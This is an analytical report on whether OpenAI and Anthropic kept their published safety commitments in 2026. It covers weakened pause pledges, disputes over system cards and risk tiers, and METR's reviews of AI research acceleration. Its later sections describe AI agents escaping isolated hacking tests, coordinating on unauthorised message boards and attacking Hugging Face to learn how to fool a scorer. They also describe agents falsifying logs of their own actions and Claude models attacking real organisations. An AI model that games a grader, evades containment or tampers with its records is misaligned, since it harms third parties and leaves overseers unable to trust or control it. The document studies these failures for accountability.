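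Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI says its newest systems have outgrown a document written largely in December 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also says the Hugging Face break-in made its work on safeguards more urgent. Some of OpenAI's new rules were stricter, though rewriting a rule just as it starts to apply looks suspicious. The company made constant monitoring mandatory in a major stage of training for its most capable models, which took about 20 percent more computing. It also aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

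### The charge of moving the goalposts

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

For the index, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey, which four of the companies did not answer. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+,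 and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

The grades warrant caution because the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, several of the panellists share its concerns, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls.

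The finding on weakened pledges is more solid than the grades because it depends much less on the panel's judgement. Anyone can compare Anthropic's texts and see that the general commitment to pause is gone. OpenAI's case is less clear, since its 2025 framework still promises to halt at Critical but also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival lacks them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what Anthropic wrote. The company must still explain publicly why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. But Russell is right that the commitment has weakened, because Anthropic now has to publish an explanation where it previously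 had to meet a condition before going ahead.

The companies and their critics disagree mainly about what the original promises were for. It is sensible for a company to revise its framework as circumstances change if the framework is its current best plan. But if the framework is meant to give the public a reason to trust the company without outside oversight, the company has to keep its promises even when it would rather break them.

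### Compliant but less constrained

A company can comply with its policy by changing what it does or by changing what the policy allows. Like New York's police auditors, a reviewer who looks only at the current text will miss changes to the policy.

Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

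The February 2026 revision works the same way with much higher stakes. Suppose a new model crosses a threshold, Anthropic's safeguards aren't good enough, and a careless rival is about to release something similar. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back or openly change its rules. Under the current one, it could publish a Risk Report admitting the danger, explain why it thinks going ahead is better than stopping, and get approval from the board and the trust. An auditor would find all the documents in order, even though Anthropic had released the model without the safeguards the earlier policy required.

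Reviewers can catch this by checking whether an earlier version would have allowed the same decision. Anthropic makes that fairly easy because it keeps old versions online and publishes marked-up comparisons for most revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments across the industry had weakened without clear justification. They also noted that when a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has adapted its commitments or weakened them.

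A company with loose promises may still act cautiously. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists it among the company's voluntary actions. If the policy didn't require the pause, Anthropic could presumably end it at any time and still comply fully.

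## Have AI developers done what they published?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance, so outsiders have had to judge it from what the companies publish.

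### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that reuse the White House's wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the full team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children" without saying how.

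The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. The researchers looked only at what companies disclosed, and only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure. A company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it to potential thieves. Still, at least one company earned the point for each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose something.

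Companies averaged 34 percent on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. A lack of published information is more revealing here because a reward scheme only works if people know about it. A company that has published nothing about one probably doesn't have one.

Some of the scores are too generous. Wang and colleagues gave 14 companies full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, often because they made no models that produce either. That commitment is worth four of the 30 points, or 13 percent, equal to Apple's entire score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

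A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but that reporting also helps them sell the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the next eight. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

Critics of AI companies sometimes blur the difference between breaking a promise and falling short of a standard. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Despite its title, the announcement's main finding is that companies fall short of "emerging global standards", and a company could keep all its promises while missing standards it never adopted.

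### From missing system cards to missing contents

The White House commitments included public reports on the capabilities and safety of powerful new models, and developers usually provide these in system cards. In spring 2025, two large developers departed from this practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

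OpenAI had a better excuse than Google, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, and OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google's label for Gemini 2.5 Pro mattered less, because people were using the model for weeks without a model card.

SB 53 has since required a report with each new model in California, and OpenAI's three major releases between June and September 2026 all had system cards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, when it launched the model. Six days later it revised the section on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The revised section adds that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI recorded the revision in a public change log, so readers can see that the first version was less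 cautious.

The main disputes in 2026 have been about what OpenAI left out of its system cards and how it interpreted its own rules.

### Two readings of one OpenAI rule

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for hacking ability. The watchdog The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment.

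OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the extra safeguards. It said they apply only when a model combines high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to operate independently for long periods, and its tests had not found that autonomy in the model. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

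OpenAI published the clarification with the model, so outsiders could not dispute it before the release. OpenAI decided both what the rule meant and whether the model had the ability the rule depended on. Its staff may well have always intended this reading, but the reading would have been much more convincing if OpenAI had published it before having a model that the rule might delay.

This case doesn't establish a breach, because the rule is ambiguous and each side's position is defensible. California's attorney general could ask a court to decide between them, but a lawsuit would be slow, and customers are already using the model.

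### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September complaint depends less on interpretation. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by omitting risk tiers from its system cards. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists tiers for all four categories of danger, but according to Forlini, the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra never mention them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

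OpenAI says it complied and points to its older Preparedness Framework. When it published the newer document in May, OpenAI described it as applying "relevant parts" of the older one to specific legal obligations. On this view, an assessment under the older framework might reasonably substitute for a tier where both frameworks cover the same danger, as they do for hacking.

This defence is weaker for the other dangers. The older framework doesn't cover loss of control, and in 2025 it stopped covering persuasion, the nearest counterpart to harmful manipulation. Astra's system card reports alignment tests, which are relevant to loss of control. But readers still can't tell which tier OpenAI thinks the model belongs in, and therefore which precautions OpenAI must take.

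OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers before each release and left them out of the cards. In that case it would have kept its promise to assign tiers, and the dispute would be about SB 53's separate duty to summarise risk assessments for the public. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could probably settle this in a day by looking for tier assignments that predate each release. OpenAI could also end the argument by publishing the tiers, but it didn't mention any in its statements to Forlini.

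OpenAI could pay at most $3 million if each release counts as one violation. No public ruling on the allegation appears to have been issued by early December 2026. The suit that California's attorney general filed in November centres on the Hugging Face break-in.

The Midas Project says it has found a "consistent pattern" in which companies seem not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. It may be right, but it looks for violations and has much less reason to record the times a company followed its rules, so its list can't show how often companies break their promises.

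### What happened to Anthropic's weapons safeguards

Anthropic has kept some of the promises that outsiders can check most easily, including those on the timing of its Risk Reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. This met its six-month deadline, counting from the date of the February policy. The 30-day gap between the end of the period covered and publication was the longest Anthropic allows.

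Anthropic also applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards included its screening software, known as classifiers. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because it could have waited for firmer evidence that the model was dangerous.

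But for the next eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not run the classifiers on its contractors' 133 million chats. Contractors are presumably easier to identify than anonymous members of the public, which limits the danger. Even so, this was a long gap in one of the company's most important safeguards, and Anthropic didn't notice it for most of that time.

The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own August Risk Report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company also changed its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, although the new rating was still no worse than "low". Anthropic published this unflattering news before anyone else found it, which fits the optimistic account of self-description. Outsiders could not easily have found the gap, because the filters worked in the public version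 of Claude.

The disclosure also shows why outsiders can only partly check a promise to install a safeguard. Researchers could send dangerous requests to Claude and find that the classifiers worked, but they would need a list of every route into the model to discover that one had no classifiers.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI gave Astra a rating that was likely to cause the company trouble. Its framework leaves enough discretion that OpenAI could have tried to argue that the model was only High for hacking. Instead, it made its 7 August announcement before it had confirmed the Critical rating and while the model was still unreleased. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*, reports that OpenAI paused work, moved Astra into isolated testing and committed to an outside evaluation.

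OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after the first warning. The Preparedness Framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough, so the release doesn't by itself break the promise. Whether the safeguards were good enough is much harder to judge.

OpenAI reports in its safety summary that Astra responds more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests from real users and from testers trying to provoke it. The improvement is welcome, but a comparison with a less capable model can't show that the safeguards are adequate. If Astra failed half as often but each failure could do ten times as much damage, the expected damage would be five times as high.

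Astra, the first model that OpenAI considers capable of the most serious attacks, may also be harder to supervise than its predecessor. Park reports in *OpenAI’s Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* that Astra's design makes the record of its internal reasoning significantly less legible. Monitors that rely on this record would get less usable information from it.

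The Critical rating is still good evidence that OpenAI's tests can produce an unwelcome result and that the company will publish it. But customers may read such a rating as proof that a model is powerful, so the announcement could have attracted business as well as scrutiny, which makes the evidence weaker.

### How much was AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

Anthropic can meet the July 2026 version of its threshold for automated AI research through a doubling in the pace of progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The doubling can be observed or expected, and is measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

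METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice reviewed what Anthropic wrote about the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low. METR agreed, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model, but thought the report didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR considered the survey too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

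In November METR found a more important problem in the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

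The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the company's doubt about whether it was already past the threshold, which is what a reader would most want to know. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is 1.5 percent below the threshold of two. No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to detect that difference. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

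METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two organisations disagreed mainly about how close Anthropic was to a warning sign it had defined itself.

METR published its own estimate the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given METR staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team judged that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly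 80 percent of the increase.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many tests rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. With different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The comparison period also matters, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, the later speed-up would look larger than it was.

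Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and identify the redactions that mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

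Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

### Why would Anthropic understate it?

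Both problems METR found appear to have made Anthropic's models seem less worrying. Counting a missing answer as a "no" presumably made a model look less able to automate research, and the August wording made the threshold seem further away. Two examples are far too few to establish a pattern, particularly since the first involved one survey response.

It's also not obvious which way Anthropic would have skewed the figure to serve its own interests. A lower figure would have reassured regulators and given rivals less information about its lead. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many investors would have been pleased to hear that its research was accelerating.

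Anthropic's published statements changed quickly that autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces some of the earlier estimates, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) covers the November filings.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Speed-up or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public Risk Report | Less than 2 |
| August | Private version of the Risk Report | Just below 2, plausibly above |
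| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Zinner points out that the last two rows, which look contradictory, can both be true. The system card concerns a single model, while the prospectus describes where Anthropic expected its research to go. Anthropic wrote that it based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

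Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had argued four days earlier that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company did not need to wait for proof that the pace had doubled. It did not need proof in August either, when it told the public that it had not yet reached a factor of two but privately thought it might have.

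### What the November declaration commits Anthropic to

Anthropic acted against its own convenience in at least one respect when it declared the threshold met. Only Anthropic can determine that it has crossed this threshold, so outsiders could not have forced the declaration. The measurements were also uncertain enough that the company could have defended waiting several more months.

It's hard to tell how much the policy contributed to Anthropic's declaration. Anthropic made the declaration five days after METR published its assessment, in a prospectus, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits from investors. Either the assessment or the risk of lawsuits could have encouraged Anthropic to be more candid. It may also have been moving towards the decision anyway, since it had already written, in the same week that METR published, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

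Anthropic had also changed the threshold. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the policy changes since the previous report. A company deserves close scrutiny when it revises a threshold that its models are approaching. Anthropic made this revision public, and it still declared the threshold met four months after the July policy took effect.

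The declaration should bring into force Anthropic's promise to log all critical development work and search the logs. The August report already described in detail how the company monitored internal use of its models, and included a section on the limitations. Some of the required system may therefore have existed before the declaration, but outsiders can't see whether it covers all critical work.

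Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 under the six-month rule. If the company describes the logging only in general terms, readers will know that it has published on time but not whether it has applied the safeguard.

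## What did the 2026 agent incidents show about the developers' descriptions?

Outsiders rarely see how an AI company contains and monitors models it hasn't released. In 2026, incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic revealed part of this process during tests of hacking ability, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) try to break into practice targets. Developers turn off some safeguards for these tests to learn what the models can do, so the developers rely on the test environment to keep the agents away from real systems.

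| | OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic's fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer said or intended | Agents had no direct internet access and worked separately | Claude had no internet access | Claude had no internet access |
| When it happened | 11 to 13 July | From April | January |
| Who detected it first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Anthropic |
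| Time until the developer knew | Nine days | About three months for the earliest | About seven months |
| Who told the public | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Anthropic on 30 July | Anthropic on 9 September |

### How isolated were OpenAI's tests?

In its first account of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment", where agents can use the network only to install software through an internal service. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart, but both barriers failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

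The isolation had failed well before July. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that agents in training were leaving each other messages by 12 May and had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. OpenAI's staff and security systems picked up several signs of trouble:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and going online | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or see its significance |
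| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
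| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI investigated, and linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The claim of isolation probably began as an honest mistake. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. But by late June, some of its staff knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating with each other, and OpenAI restarted the tests in July without understanding what the communication meant.

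Whoever wrote OpenAI's July statement may not have known that people had seen the safeguard fail in May. If they did know, the phrase "highly isolated" was misleading. If they didn't, OpenAI vouched for the safeguard without first hearing from those people.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly about the missed warnings. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post for general readers, says they "should have". OpenAI accepts more blame in the post but leaves out what may be the technical report's most damaging details, the 27 June alert and the advice to let the test continue.

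### Monitors that did not cover the test

OpenAI does not seem to have broken any published rule by running the test as it did. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet warned that any model might have reached that threshold. SB 53 lets companies decide how to address the risks of internal use.

The bigger problem was that OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover these hacking tests. OpenAI already used the software to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many of its most important training runs and most of its internal coding agents. Someone who knew this would probably have assumed that it monitored the hacking tests too. Anthropic's weapons filters had a similar gap.

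OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it had learned about this attack, so the comparison favors the current monitors. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the responders who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

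OpenAI also reports that, in a later experiment, agents given the instructions and software setup it uses for ChatGPT customers were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. This is reassuring about the public product, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without those protections.

### How OpenAI's story changed

On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which gave OpenAI too much credit. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's investigation began with an alert about a different intrusion, by agents into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected the two after finding Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files and comparing findings with Hugging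 Face.

The first statement also did not mention that the agents had used accounts on other services. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. The next day Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identified one of those affected as a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal said its own platform had not been compromised.

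Most of these corrections made OpenAI look worse. The trouble had started earlier and affected more organisations than the public first heard. This alone doesn't show bad faith, because any company that publishes early and keeps investigating will tend to find more. OpenAI had labelled its first findings as preliminary, but it wrote "all evidence suggests" about the agents' motives, which sounded more certain than that.

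### What METR added

OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it, because they believed it would check how they had got their answers. They could already produce an acceptable answer to any task without solving it, having worked out how within hours of finding each other.

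OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. The agents could have submitted their fake answers and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's shorter August post gives much the same explanation, but OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions.

The difference matters for claims about monitoring because agents trying to fool a scorer have a reason to tamper with the record, while agents trying only to get answers may leave an accurate record of how they stole them. METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 percent. All the examples it found were small experiments.

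OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, but METR believed it was reading the real record. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, so the public still doesn't know which is right.

The two accounts also differ on how unusual the behaviour was. OpenAI called the incident an "outlier" caused by a rare combination of events, including tasks that were impossible to solve. There is good evidence that those tasks contributed. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The attack may have been rare, but it grew out of a more common behaviour. Several OpenAI researchers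 told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

METR's account also has serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates for METR to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions, none of which covered whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. METR therefore couldn't examine why the warnings in May and June had so little effect. The answer would help show whether OpenAI had described its safeguards honestly.

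Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not run the main model involved, and they had so much material that they used AI agents to read much of it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR said the report omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its editorial judgements.

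OpenAI responded well to METR's requests. It first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected, then nearly 1,200 after METR pointed out gaps. METR substantially revised its report as a result, which suggests that a review of only OpenAI's first selection would have been less accurate.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and argued that the law should force companies to accept independent investigations of severe incidents. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR reports that the instructions allowed only one intended way of solving each task, so the agents knew they were cheating.

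### Anthropic's tests were not offline

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

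In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic misinformed its own model, but this was clearly an honest mistake, because the company had nothing to gain from it. The mistake probably made the incidents worse, since Claude mistook many of the real systems it found for part of the exercise. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was on the real internet, then rejected it. In all four of its runs, however, Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real and kept attacking.

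Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the test logs as they came in would have helped. It had written in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April, that its monitoring had improved. That may well have been true, but the claim only compared the monitoring with what it had been before, so readers could not tell from it that the company could miss real break-ins for months.

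Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI-assisted search of the 141,000 transcripts initially missed a fourth incident. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In a larger search, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

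Anthropic's explanation of the incidents has held up less well than its account of the facts. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values or judgement. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain that incident. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic revised its explanation in September.

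### How much credit do the companies deserve?

Anthropic's disclosure is the better evidence of candour. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusions, so it could probably have kept quiet. It stopped its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts. Four days later it told the organisations it could reach, and it published three days after that.

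OpenAI also went public quickly, the day after it made the connection. But it had much less choice, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI's later decision to publish the 27 June alert counts for more, because outsiders might never have learned of the alert otherwise.

OpenAI and Anthropic might not have found their incidents if Hugging Face had not been monitoring its own network. OpenAI's investigation depended partly on what Hugging Face had found, and Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's announcement. Developers that have not searched may have similar incidents in their logs. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies before July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

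In September, OpenAI said that its agents had also sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*). A month earlier, it had written that the Hugging Face activity had no impact on customer data. Both statements can be true because they concern different activity, but a customer who read only the earlier statement would have been too reassured. Brinsa also cites an Axios report that companies and researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

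### New deadlines and official investigations

Under OpenAI's August plan, responders have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert from the monitors is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. An outsider with the alert logs could check whether they met this deadline. The plan was much vaguer about telling the victims. OpenAI promised only to clarify who would coordinate notifications "where appropriate". In September, OpenAI set deadlines for reporting incidents.

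Officials have also started asking questions that METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading claims to consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Brinsa reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR. That could give regulators valuable evidence, but it could also make companies more reluctant to give evaluators access.

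California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reports that the suit calls the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. OpenAI's own timeline could help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable, since agents had gone online without permission in May and taken control of an internal service in June. OpenAI can answer that it rebuilt that service before resuming the tests, and that the agents then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw. To show that OpenAI knowingly misled people, the state would need evidence, such as internal messages, of what the people who wrote its public statements knew at the time.

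By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has the power to act, because the EU AI Act's research exemption may cover such tests.

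## Does publishing your own rules hold off regulation?

Officials investigating AI developers can only enforce existing laws, and an industry's self-published policies may affect what laws get passed. Lawmakers could take the policies as a reason to leave the industry alone, or they could copy them into law.

### How much self-regulation stops a law?

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that pollute and consumers who want them to pollute less. Consumers can get a law only by organising and lobbying, which is expensive. The firms can first cut pollution voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether a law would benefit them enough to justify organising and lobbying for one.

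Suppose safeguards come in levels from 0 to 10, and each level is worth $10 million to the public and costs the industry $6 million. A $30 million campaign would win a law requiring level 8. If the industry does nothing, the campaign gains the public $80 million. If the industry voluntarily adopts level 5, the campaign would add only three levels, worth $30 million, which is no more than the campaign costs. The industry then spends $30 million on safeguards instead of the $48 million the law would have cost it.

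| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary level that just prevents it | Value to the public | Industry's saving compared with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7 | $70 million | $6 million |
| $30 million | 5 | $50 million | $18 million |
| $60 million | 2 | $20 million | $36 million |
| $80 million | 0 | Nothing | $48 million |

At level 5 the public gets $50 million of benefit, the same as if it had fought for the law and gained $80 million minus the cost of the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which both sides gain once the cost of influencing policy is counted. But the industry offers less when its opponents are harder to organise, and people who might one day suffer from a rare AI disaster are about as hard to organise as any group.

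The model also assumes that consumers can see what they are getting. If the industry claims level 5 but delivers level 2, the public loses $30 million of benefit and has no reason to restart the campaign. The industry could also backslide to level 2 without provoking the campaigners if they have disbanded and starting again would cost $60 million.

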